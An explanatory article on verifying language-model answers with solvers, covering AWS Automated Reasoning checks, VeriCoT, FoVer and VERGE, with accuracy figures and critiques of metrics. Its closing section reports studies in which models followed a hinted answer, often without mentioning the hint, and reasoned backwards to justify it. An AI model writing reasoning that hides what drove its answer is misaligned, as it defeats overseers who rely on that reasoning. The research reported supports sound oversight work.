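NSVIF writes new checks for every request, which suits instructions that change each time. A refund policy stays the same for months and covers every customer, so a company can translate it into logic once, correct the translation and test thousands of answers against it. Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells as part of its Bedrock service for running language models, work this way. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for AWS, describe the design and test its accuracy in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. CAV, a leading conference on formal verification, lists the paper among the industrial experience reports and case studies in its 2026 *Accepted Papers*.

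According to *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), most developers who use a language model as the judge put the policy in its prompt and ask for a verdict. The model then has to interpret the policy, interpret the answer and do the reasoning at once. ARc instead uses language models for the interpretation and a solver for the reasoning.

### From a document to variables and rules

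The first part of ARc turns a policy document into a policy model, which is a list of variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. This takes four steps:

1. The program splits the document into passages, because language models make more mistakes with long texts.
2. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express, and writes variables and rules for them. If it makes a syntax error, the program returns the error and the model tries again.
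3. The program compares the embeddings of variables from different passages. It merges variables that appear to mean the same thing, and renames any that share a name but differ in meaning.
4. The program puts all the rules together and drops duplicates.

SMT-LIB puts the operator first. If a park charges 75% of its base fee in the low season, the rule looks like this:

(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))

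The arrow stands for "if … then". Each variable is true or false, a number, or one value from a fixed list. Rules can use arithmetic, "and", "or" and "not", but not quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). An and colleagues left quantifiers out because policies written for people rarely need complicated ones. In their largest trial, a 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

Every variable also has a plain English description, which the language models later use to match a customer's words to the variable. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. If the variable tenureMonths is described only as "How long the employee has worked," a model may record two years of service as 2 instead of 24. AWS has since added a tool that rewrites unclear descriptions automatically, which it announced in *Automated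 Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

The rules need checking too, because a small slip can change what they mean. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* gives a sample rule for parental leave with the comment "12+ months", but the formula requires tenureMonths > 12. An employee with exactly 12 months of service fits the comment but fails the formula. According to the same guide, a solver applies all rules at once, with no order of priority. An exception for final-sale items therefore has to be part of the refund rule's condition, because a separate rule would contradict it. Automatic translation can also cause such contradictions. ARc displays the rules as English sentences built from fixed templates so that people who don't know formal logic can review them.

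### From an answer to a verdict

The second part of ARc runs after each answer an assistant gives. Language models translate the question and the answer into premises and a conclusion. If the online shop's assistant writes, "Your jacket arrived 19 days ago and wasn't on final sale, so you can have a refund", the premises are days = 19 and final_sale = false, and the conclusion is refund = true. A longer answer may contain several such pairs, and ARc tests each separately.

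Because any model can mistranslate, ARc has three translate the same text independently. A solver then compares the translations by meaning, so "days ≤ 30" and "not days > 30" count as the same. Each pair of premises P and conclusion C gets a confidence score:

confidence = (translations that support "if P, then C") / (all translations)

A translation supports the pair if it entails "if P, then C" and does not contradict P. Without the second condition, a translation that contradicts P would count as support, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its premise is false.

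Suppose the customer writes that the jacket came two weeks ago. If two models record 14 days and the third records 2, the first reading scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, so neither reading leads to a verdict on the refund. The score measures agreement, so a mistake that all three models make still scores 3/3.

If the translations agree, the solver tests the pair against the policy model. In the table below, M stands for all the rules in the policy model. The examples assume that a customer is entitled to a refund if and only if the item arrived at most 30 days ago and was not on final sale.

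| Verdict | Condition | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds the length limits | An answer about hundreds of orders |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | "Two weeks ago" becomes 14 days in one translation and 2 in another |
| NoTranslations | The models cannot express the text in the policy's variables | "Our jackets are made in Portugal" |
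| Impossible | M entails that P is false | The customer mentions 19 days since delivery, then 40 |
| Invalid | M and P together entail that C is false | "It arrived 40 days ago, so you can have a refund" |
| Valid | M and P together entail C | "It arrived 19 days ago and wasn't on final sale, so you can have a refund" |
| Satisfiable | M and P together entail neither C nor its denial | "It arrived 19 days ago, so you can have a refund" |

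ARc tries the conditions in this order. It has to test for Impossible before Invalid and Valid because, when the premises contradict the rules, no situation satisfies both. The premises and rules together then entail every conclusion and its denial, so the solver could prove both that the customer gets a refund and that she doesn't.

ARc explains each verdict. For Valid, Invalid and Impossible, it lists the rules that led to the verdict. For Satisfiable, it gives one scenario in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. In the table's example, the jacket would be on final sale in only one of the two scenarios. For TranslationAmbiguous, it shows two of the competing translations and a situation in which they differ.

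When an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst of the individual verdicts. AWS ranks them from worst to best as TranslationAmbiguous, Impossible, Invalid, Satisfiable and Valid, but leaves out NoTranslations. If the assistant promises a refund and a free courier, and the policy has no variable for couriers, the overall result could apparently be Valid even though ARc hasn't checked the courier promise. ARc lists the untranslated parts separately, so the developer's program should check that list before showing the answer to the customer.

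The refund rule needs the words "only if". The policy in the first section's solver example read "if days ≤ 30 and final_sale is false, then refund is true", which doesn't cover late returns. With that rule alone, a promised refund on day 40 is Satisfiable, since nothing contradicts it. An example in AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* has the same gap. Its policy is "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave", and the page gives Invalid as the verdict on an answer that grants leave after three months. That is correct only if the formal rule also excludes everyone with less than a year. The verdict matters because AWS advises developers not to show Invalid answers but lets them show Satisfiable ones with a caveat.

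### The park-admission example

An and colleagues illustrate the Satisfiable verdict with a park's prices. Regular admission costs $50, and the park charges 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of the final fee with credits. Credits cost $0.60 each, are worth $1 and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the visitor's total expense.

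A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. The table shows the price with and without credits.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Fee after the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| Fee with the $10 processing charge | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Part of the fee paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
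| Price of the credits | $0 | $9 |
| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Expense with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short, and with 15 credits she has about six cents left over. Using credits shrinks her discount by $5.625, but she saves $6 by paying $9 for $15 worth of admission. No other purchase works, because ten credits would save only $4 and 20 would cover more than half the fee.

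In the paper's example, all three models agree on the translation. The premises are that she is a senior, that it is low season and that she has $35.40, and the conclusion is that she cannot enter. Because the premises leave open whether she buys credits, the solver finds a situation in which she buys three packs and gets in, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. It also finds one in which she buys none and doesn't get in, so the premises don't rule the conclusion out. ARc returns Satisfiable and shows both situations.

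A ticket clerk would probably go further and call the chatbot's answer wrong. The visitor asked whether she can get in, and she can if she buys 15 credits. Expressing her question in logic would require a quantifier, as in "there is a number of credits such that she can afford the fee", and ARc's logic has no quantifiers. The translation treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about her, like her age, although she can choose it. ARc still doesn't approve the answer, and the scenario with credits contains the information the chatbot needs to write a better one.

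An and colleagues also gave the policy and the answer to two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both judged the answer valid. They considered credits but dismissed them because of the smaller discount, without working out the price.

### The main accuracy test

To measure how often ARc is right, An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under stated conditions. They took 377 correct answers and made wrong ones by altering them mechanically. If a correct answer were "Yes, if the jacket arrived within 30 days", the alterations would work like this:

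- In 112 items they reversed the answer and kept the condition ("No, if the jacket arrived within 30 days").
- In 56 they removed the condition ("Yes").
- In 4 they merged contradictory answers under the same conditions.

They also included 14 questions that the documents don't answer, for a total of 563 items, 186 of which a checker should not approve. They called the set ConditionalQA-logic and ran every item three times, because language models' output varies from run to run. This produced 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on right answers and 558 on wrong ones, counting the unanswerable questions as wrong. ARc had translated the documents into rules automatically, and nobody had corrected the rules.

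Only a Valid verdict counted as approval. ARc approved 179 answers, of which 169 were right and 10 were wrong, so its precision was 94.4%. Its recall was 14.9%, because it did not approve the other 962 right answers.

An and colleagues ran other checkers on the same items. Some were language models that received the document and a prompt explaining the seven verdicts. FACTS Grounding is a set of prompts that ask a model whether a document supports an answer. SelfCheckGPT has a model generate several answers and checks whether they agree. LINC and Logic-LM, like ARc, translate text into logic for a solver.

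| Checker | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three model verdicts that all agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 89.2% | 86.3% |
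| FACTS Grounding, whole answer | 991 | 274 | 78.3% | 87.6% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 86.4% | 18.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 98.7% | 6.6% |

ARc made far fewer false approvals than any model-based checker, but mostly because it approved so few answers. Its precision was only 1.7 points above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. That gap may be due to chance, since ARc's 10 false approvals came from at most 10 different items. Claude approved 453 more right answers than ARc and 39 more wrong ones, or about 12 extra right answers for each extra wrong one. A company should prefer ARc if one wrong approval does it more harm than holding back 12 right answers, which is plausible for a promise about a mortgage but doubtful for a promise of a $120 refund. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and a current one might do better,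 both as a judge and as a translator inside ARc.

Requiring three translations to agree prevented 17 of the 27 false approvals that ARc made with a single translation, but it also eliminated 148 correct approvals, nearly half the total. Requiring two of the three to agree restored only 22 of these correct approvals and added four false ones.

In another experiment, An and colleagues gave the three-verdict model judge ARc's extracted rules instead of the original document. Its wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18 and its correct approvals from 304 to 259, in a slightly smaller set of decisions. Its precision was 93.5%, close to ARc's, even without a solver. Some of ARc's caution may therefore come from having the policy as explicit rules. When the judge had both the rules and the document, it became more lenient and approved 37 wrong answers.

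### LINC and Logic-LM

LINC and Logic-LM, both from 2023, show that a solver doesn't guarantee high precision. LINC has a language model translate the text into first-order logic, which has quantifiers, and passes the result to Prover9, a theorem prover. It samples several translations from one model, runs the prover on each and takes the majority result. Logic-LM can translate into several kinds of logic, and has the model revise a translation when the solver reports an error. An and colleagues adapted Logic-LM to use Prover9 as well.

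LINC wrongly approved only one answer, but it approved just 76 in total and failed to translate the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions. Logic-LM failed to translate it in 1,149, yet 33 of the 243 answers it did approve were wrong, so its precision was lower than that of a language model working alone. Prover9 presumably reasoned correctly from the translations it received, so the wrong approvals probably came from translations that it could read but that misrepresented the text.

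LINC and Logic-LM may have such high failure rates because they translate the background rules and the question together for every item, so each decision requires a new translation of a long policy document. ARc translates the document once, repairs errors at that stage and reuses the result, and it failed to give a verdict in only five decisions. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the older systems, since a competitor adapted them and ran them on a task they were not designed for.

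ARc also checks its translations differently from LINC, comparing the translations themselves instead of voting on their outcomes. Suppose one translation records that the jacket arrived 14 days ago and another records two days ago. Both lead to a refund, so an outcome vote counts them as agreeing, while ARc finds that they differ. This stricter check can hold back an answer that would have been right under either reading. But it also catches a misreading that doesn't affect this customer's refund, which an outcome vote would miss.

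### Soundness and precision

An and colleagues summarize ARc's performance as "99% soundness". In logic, a sound method of proof never derives a false conclusion from true premises. The paper uses the word for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (false approvals / all decisions)

For ARc this is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. LINC, at 99.9%, was the only other checker above the authors' 99% target.

The measure divides by all decisions, including the 1,510 in which ARc did not approve the answer. A checker that never approves an answer therefore scores 100%. One that approves everything scores about 67% on this test, because 558 of the 1,689 answers were wrong. A checker that approved 3% of answers at random would score about 99%, although a third of its approvals would be wrong.

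Precision is the share of approvals that are correct. Ten of ARc's 179 approvals were wrong, or about one in 18. A customer who receives an approved answer can use this error rate to judge how far to trust the answer.

AWS had already advertised a similar number. Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and the launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), repeats the figure. Neither describes a test or defines accuracy, and both came out three months before Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted the first version of the ARc paper, so the number may come from another measurement. Taken literally, "accuracy at detecting correct responses" means recall, the share of correct responses that a checker detects, and ARc's recall on this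 test was 14.9%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, and only its soundness exceeded 99%.

An and colleagues say they prefer soundness because of who uses ARc. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval, which soundness measures. At ARc's rate on this test, a company with 5,000 requests a day could expect about 30 wrong approvals. The researchers acknowledge that a checker can improve its soundness by withholding answers, so they also report recall. They regard a withheld answer as a deferral, because the application can revise it or pass it to a person.

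This is a reasonable argument for reporting the number, but a poor one for making it the headline. Soundness depends heavily on how good the assistant already is. In the first section's notation, where r is the share of answers that are right and a is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes,

soundness = 1 − (1 − r)a.

This formula leaves out the share of right answers that the checker holds back. If 95% of a shop's answers are right, approving all of them without a checker gives 95% soundness. If ARc's error rates stayed the same as in the test, its soundness would be 99.9% and its precision 99.4%, but it would approve only about 14% of the answers. A buyer who saw only the soundness figure would not know that six out of seven answers need some other handling.

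These rates may differ for a real chatbot. An and colleagues note that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the errors language models make on their own. A model might invent a fee or confuse two kinds of ticket, and the test contains no such alterations. On the other hand, the test used uncorrected policies, and the researchers found that human corrections improved both soundness and recall on one airline's policy.

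### Vague rules, discretion and false premises

Some policies are so vague that a solver can check little, even when the translation is faithful. *interwhen* gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples of rules that are hard to check reliably. A developer can replace the first with "respond within two hours", which a program can test exactly. But someone has to choose the two-hour limit, and the original rule provides no way to judge that choice.

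A rule can look precise and still be ambiguous. An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy into logic. Under the policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund when their flight departs at least five hours late. The five-hour threshold is easy to write in logic, but it is unclear whether a passenger who waited and then took the flight is entitled to anything, since other parts of the policy limit refunds to people who didn't travel. It is also unclear what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. A solver needs a single reading of each rule, and only the airline can decide which one it meant.

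Other rules deliberately leave the decision to a person. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* lists "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" and leave "subject to manager approval" among the rules unsuitable for translation. A developer could still add a variable for the manager's approval and a rule that nobody gets leave without it. If the assistant then promised leave before the manager had decided, the verdict would be Satisfiable, and the two scenarios would differ in whether the manager had approved. The check could therefore stop the assistant from announcing a decision the manager hasn't made.

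The most practical weakness is that ARc takes many of its premises from the customer's question, and the solver treats them as true. If a customer writes that the jacket arrived 19 days ago when it arrived 40 days ago, ARc correctly translates the claim into the premise days = 19, the refund follows from the rules, and the verdict is Valid. A customer could give the wrong date deliberately or by mistake. AWS states that the checks evaluate exactly the text they receive, and recommends separate filters against manipulated input.

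*LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a system that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as issuing a refund, before the agent carries it out. The system compares the action with a policy that people have reviewed, a trusted record of the current situation and the history of what the agent has done. The paper states that its guarantees depend on the formal specification and trusted inputs. The shop could likewise take the delivery date and final-sale status from its own database and compare them with what the customer wrote. For some facts, though, it has no record. If the policy also required the jacket to be unworn, the assistant would have only the customer's word until the parcel came back, so it could safely promise only a refund conditional on the jacket passing inspection.

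## Checks on each step of the reasoning

ARc tests whether an answer follows from a company's rules. Many models also write out their reasoning, which can be wrong even when the answer is right. Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "Your jacket arrived 19 days ago, and we accept returns for 60 days, so you can have a refund." The shop's actual limit is 30 days, so the customer is entitled to the refund, and a checker that tests only the conclusion passes the answer. But a customer who relies on the 60-day limit may try to return the next jacket on day 45 and be refused a refund.

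The mistake doesn't change the conclusion because 19 is below both limits. In other cases two errors cancel out, or the false step is a side remark that the conclusion doesn't need. To find such errors, a checker has to test each step against the source documents and the steps before it.

### Right answers with wrong steps

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They labelled the first false step, if any, in each solution, using annotations by physicists and by language models. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of these, the answer didn't depend on the error, which was in an abandoned or repaired line of thought, a side remark, or a calculation whose exact result didn't matter.

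In the other two, the argument was wrong and the answer was right by chance. One question was whether a certain frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player attaches a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The frequency also falls, but for a different reason.

Other studies report far more flawed reasoning, mostly from weaker models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the right answers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis of mathematics olympiad problems, in which only 12.5% of the right answers from OpenAI's o1 had fully correct reasoning. The rates also depend on what counts as a flaw. If Yeadon and colleagues had counted only errors that the answer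 depended on, their rate would have been 1% instead of 16%.

Yeadon and colleagues also had eight models check the solutions. When the researchers told them the right answer, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. They caught no more of the false steps behind right answers, although the prompt warned that a right answer doesn't make the reasoning sound. In a further test, the researchers told seven of the models that wrong answers were correct. The models then reported errors in those solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. A model that appears to be checking an argument may therefore be relying heavily on the argument's conclusion.

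### How VeriCoT checks a step

A suggested answer has no effect on a solver's verdict. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, use the solver Z3 to check a model's written reasoning. They presented the system at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and most of them work for AWS. VeriCoT keeps a list of established statements, which starts out empty, and takes the reasoning one step at a time:

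1. It formalizes the step. A language model translates the step into SMT-LIB, and adds new variables if the existing ones can't express it.
2. It tests for contradiction. If the established statements entail the step's denial, the step fails.
3. It tests for entailment. If the established statements entail the step, the step passes and joins the list.
4. It supplies missing premises. If neither test settles the matter, a language model looks for premises that would support the step in the question, the source documents or common sense. VeriCoT discards premises that conflict with the established statements, then repeats the entailment test with the rest.
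5. It judges the premises. In this optional stage, a language model decides whether each premise taken from a document is really there, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable.

The reasoning as a whole passes only if every step does. A step that fails gets one of three labels:

- *Untranslatable* means that the model couldn't express the step in the solver's language after several attempts. In one tax case, the phrase "there might be jurisdictional implications" failed because it states a possibility instead of a definite claim.
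- *Contradiction* means that the established statements rule the step out.
- *Ungrounded* means that VeriCoT found no acceptable premises from which the step follows. In plainer terms, the step is unsupported.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the process with a benefits claim. According to a document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. The table shows the model's four steps and what VeriCoT adds to each.

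| Step | In logic | Premise added | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear = 2005, and Bob is a parent who lives with him | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age ≤ 18 | Age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | For every x, if x is at most 18 and lives with a parent, x qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
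| Charlie qualifies | qualifies = true | None | |

The third step isn't in the document, but it follows from a broader rule there, because everyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. The last step needs no new premise. A user who doubts the answer can look through the list of premises for one to reject.

### Unsupported and contradictory steps

Feng and colleagues mistakenly remark that if the second step had been the incorrect statement "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would report it as inconsistent because the premise about ages contradicts it. That premise only limits Charlie's age to at most 18. He could be 14, which would make the step true, or 17, which would make it false, so the step is unsupported. To find a contradiction, the solver would also need a lower limit on his age, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one.

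| Premises available | Ages they allow in 2023 | "At most 18" | "At most 15" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year only | Any | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Birth year and upper limit | Up to 18 | Entailed | Unsupported |
| Birth year and both limits | 17 or 18 | Entailed | Contradictory |

An unsupported step, like an answer that ARc marks Satisfiable, is true in some of the situations that the premises allow and false in others, whereas a contradictory step is true in none. The label depends on which premises are given, so adding one can change it. Charlie can't have been 15 or younger in 2023, but the solver can't derive that from an upper limit. The conclusion still holds despite the wrong step, because a child of at most 15 who lives with a parent also qualifies.

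VeriCoT tests a step for contradiction before it looks for new premises, so it can label a step ungrounded even when the documents contradict it. One of the paper's examples comes from ProofWriter, a set of puzzles with invented facts and rules. The model wrote that the only animal that eats another is the mouse, which eats the tiger. This is false, because the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. But VeriCoT hadn't yet added that fact when it tested for contradiction, so it labelled the step ungrounded.

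Unsupported and contradictory steps need different fixes. An unsupported step may be true, and adding a source or weakening the wording may be enough. If a step contradicts something established earlier, one of the two has to change.

Unsupported steps also seem to be more common than contradictions. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label 2,044 reasoning steps from ten models. In questions that required finding facts in documents, 46.2% of the faulty steps made a claim that the documents didn't support. This was the largest of four categories, and contradictions were counted separately. Ungrounded steps were also the most frequent reason for failure in VeriCoT's tests.

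A checker also needs a rule for steps on which it can't reach a verdict. VeriCoT fails any step that it can't translate or support. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Chen, Cao and Pan, 2025) describes a small system for checking reasoning steps that instead counts undecided steps as correct. This default avoids false rejections but allows false approvals.

### VeriCoT's results

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 400 ProofWriter questions, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 367 questions about US tax law from SARA. They ran it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model, and a current model might translate more steps correctly. In the table, accuracy is the share of answers that were right before any filtering. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's other figures.

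| Test | Pass rate | Precision | Accuracy | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 56% | 11% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 26% | 22% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 17% | 10% |

VeriCoT passed right answers five times as often as wrong ones on ProofWriter, but passed both at similar rates on BioASQ. About 72 of the roughly 86 BioASQ answers it passed were right, compared with about 70 expected if 86 answers were picked at random. That difference could easily be chance. The gain on SARA is larger in percentage points, but it also amounts to only about four extra right answers among the 56 that passed.

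These figures understate VeriCoT's performance in one respect, because they score a step checker by whether the final answer is right. When VeriCoT rejects a correct answer, it may have correctly found a bad step or failed to translate a good one, and the test counts both cases the same way. The test also counts a passed answer as a success if the conclusion is right, even if VeriCoT missed a false step.

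Premise generation accounts for most of the pass rate. Without it, VeriCoT passed 3.3% of the answers on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. People and models both leave out obvious premises when they explain something, so a solver that works only from what the text states will reject almost every answer.

### The risk of inventing a premise

VeriCoT also risks accepting invented premises, because it asks a language model for premises that would make the step follow. For the faulty argument in the first section, "You paid by card, so you are entitled to a refund," a model could supply "Customers who pay by card are entitled to refunds," which makes the argument valid. The shop's policy contains no such rule, but the solver would accept it if it didn't conflict with anything established so far.

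The premise judge is supposed to prevent this, but it is also a model-based checker. Its verdicts give a rough idea of how often premises go wrong. It found that the documents supported 96.4% of the premises attributed to them on ProofWriter, 93.5% on SARA and 87.3% on BioASQ. On SARA, it also rejected 16% of the common-sense premises. At the BioASQ rate, if an argument uses five premises attributed to the documents and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are good is 0.873⁵, or about 51%. This may be one reason for the weak result on BioASQ.

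A set of premises can also be flawed even when each one looks right on its own. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) points out that a solver may return a valid result for the wrong problem if the model omits a premise or adds inconsistent assumptions. VeriCoT's consistency test checks for outright conflicts but not omissions.

A step can even pass without any real premise. In the puzzle about the mouse, a later step begins "Since the tiger visits the mouse" and concludes that the mouse is big, under the rule that the mouse is big if anything visits it. The model translated this as "if the tiger visits the mouse and the rule holds, then the mouse is big". That formula is always true, so it passes whether or not the tiger visits the mouse. The solver confirmed that the inference is valid, but it did not confirm the claim, implied by "since", that the tiger visits the mouse.

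*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) builds further safeguards into a system that tests whether an argument's premises entail its conclusion. A language model turns the argument into a program for Z3, listing explicit claims separately from the common knowledge it adds. The program stops with an error if the claims contradict one another, if the added knowledge conflicts with them, or if the added knowledge contains the conclusion. The last error never occurred in the experiments. That check would not catch the invented rule about card payments, because the rule leads to the conclusion without stating it.

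Pei and colleagues tested FoVer on 200 ProofWriter questions and 203 from FOLIO, a set of logic problems in more natural English. They also used 240 pieces of reasoning from REVEAL, a collection of language model reasoning that people labelled as logically correct or incorrect. REVEAL therefore tests argument checking directly, unlike VeriCoT's tests. The table gives accuracy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and counts programs that failed to run as wrong.

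| Test | Model alone | FoVer without common knowledge | FoVer with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 54.5% | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| FOLIO | 75.4% | 71.9% | 75.9% |
| REVEAL, MuSiQue questions | 64.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| REVEAL, StrategyQA questions | 75.8% | 53.3% | 68.3% |

Common knowledge helped on both sets of real model reasoning but hurt on ProofWriter, whose invented rules often conflict with it. FoVer did worse than the model alone on StrategyQA, where the questions are more abstract and ambiguous, such as whether something is "longer than every number discovered in Pi". About one in six programs for StrategyQA failed to run, and FoVer was right on 83% of the rest.

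### Sorting claims and locating conflicts

Solvers are poorly suited to ambiguous claims, however good the translation. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the claims in an answer before checking them. A language model assigns each claim to one of six types. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to the solver Z3, while common-sense, vague and probabilistic claims go to a panel of language models, which vote. For example, "The score was 110 points" goes to the solver, and "The team gave 110% effort" goes to the panel. The panel also judges any claim the solver can't process because of a translation error.

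The researchers tested the sorting on 54 claims, including 12 that they wrote to be misleading. It was right 94% of the time. Only one of the 32 claims meant for the panel went to the solver, which the researchers consider the worse kind of error because putting a vague claim into formal logic can produce a false proof. Judging by the published scores, two of the 22 claims meant for the solver went to the panel, so they did not get an exact check. The test is too small to show much about how well the sorting would work on a new kind of text.

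VERGE's other addition is a way to locate a conflict among several claims. A minimal correction set is a set of claims whose removal makes the remaining ones consistent, and from which no claim can be spared. Suppose the shop's assistant makes three claims:

- A: The jacket arrived 40 days ago.
- B: The return is within the time limit.
- C: The customer is entitled to a refund.

Under the 30-day rule, A conflicts with both B and C. Removing A leaves B and C, which are consistent. Removing B and C leaves only A. Both {A} and {B, C} are minimal correction sets, because removing B alone or C alone would still leave a conflict, but {A} is smaller.

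To be sure of finding the smallest set, a program may have to try every combination, which for 20 claims means about a million calls to the solver. VERGE uses a faster method that needs one call per claim. It sorts the claims by confidence, goes through them in order, and keeps each one consistent with those already kept. The rejected claims form the correction set. If A comes first, the method keeps A and rejects B and C, but if B comes first, it keeps B and C and rejects A.

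The smallest set can include true claims and leave out false ones. If the jacket did arrive 40 days ago, removing A would discard the only true statement and leave a promise of something the shop doesn't owe. The shop needs the delivery record to tell which side is right, because a consistency check alone can't show this. If the shop includes that record among the facts that VERGE takes as given, the solver will find that B and C each contradict it.

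VERGE sends the correction set back to the model, which revises its answer. Singh and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answers on six reasoning benchmarks, using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and up to three rounds. They also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy | AR-LSAT (law-school admission puzzles) | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) |
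|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74.5% | 91.7% | 30.5% |
| Without correction sets | 69.4% | 83.0% | 21.0% |
| Without sorting | 68.3% | 87.4% | 15.2% |
| Panel only, no solver | 61.1% | 84.6% | 13.2% |

Correction sets helped more on the puzzles, which involve many interlocking constraints, and sorting helped more on the expert questions, which use looser language. These comparisons are more informative than the system's lead over the plain model, because something other than weak reasoning probably held the plain model back. On FOLIO, plain GPT-OSS-120B scored only 32.0%, about what guessing among three options would achieve. The results measure the benefit of revision, not how many false claims VERGE catches or misses.

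VERGE's rule for accepting an answer is more lenient than VeriCoT's. A claim that the solver proves scores 1.0, one that the panel supports scores 0.9, one that is possible but unproved scores 0.7, and a contradictory one scores 0. With m as the mean of these scores and s as their standard deviation,

score = m × max(0.5, 1 − s / (m + 0.01)).

VERGE accepts an answer if it scores at least 0.75 and its claims are consistent with one another, but the consistency test skips claims already marked contradictory. Under VERGE's scoring formula, an answer with 24 proved claims and one that contradicts the source would score 0.77 and pass. Developers who want to prevent contradictions should reject any answer that contains one, whatever its score.

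### Written reasoning and how the model got its answer

All these systems check the argument the model wrote, which may not be how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a hint to the prompt that suggested an answer. Models usually chose that answer and wrote a justification for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", analysis of a model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would produce it. A step checker might catch the false value. But if the model had found a valid argument for the suggested answer, no check of its steps would have revealed the hint's influence.

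A model can write a false step and still reach the right answer, because models sometimes correct a mistake without writing the correction down. Correcting the steps also doesn't always make the answers more accurate. In *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a solver checked each step as the model wrote it, and the model had to redo the steps that failed. With Gemini 2.5 on FOLIO, the share of steps that the solver couldn't verify fell from 75.6% to 27.8%, but the accuracy of the answers also fell, from 79.3% to 77.6%. Several other models gained accuracy on the same test.

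Written reasoning seems to match the model's computation more closely on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the match tends to be good when the model needs the reasoning to perform well, and other evidence that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the role of written reasoning to task difficulty. A model may be able to answer a simple refund question without its written steps.

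For a single refund, this may not matter. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, the customer is owed the money regardless of how the model reached its answer. But a valid explanation for one customer doesn't show that the model will apply the same rule to the next, so a shop can't check the reasoning in a sample of answers and assume the rest are sound.

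## Checks of a model's answers against one another

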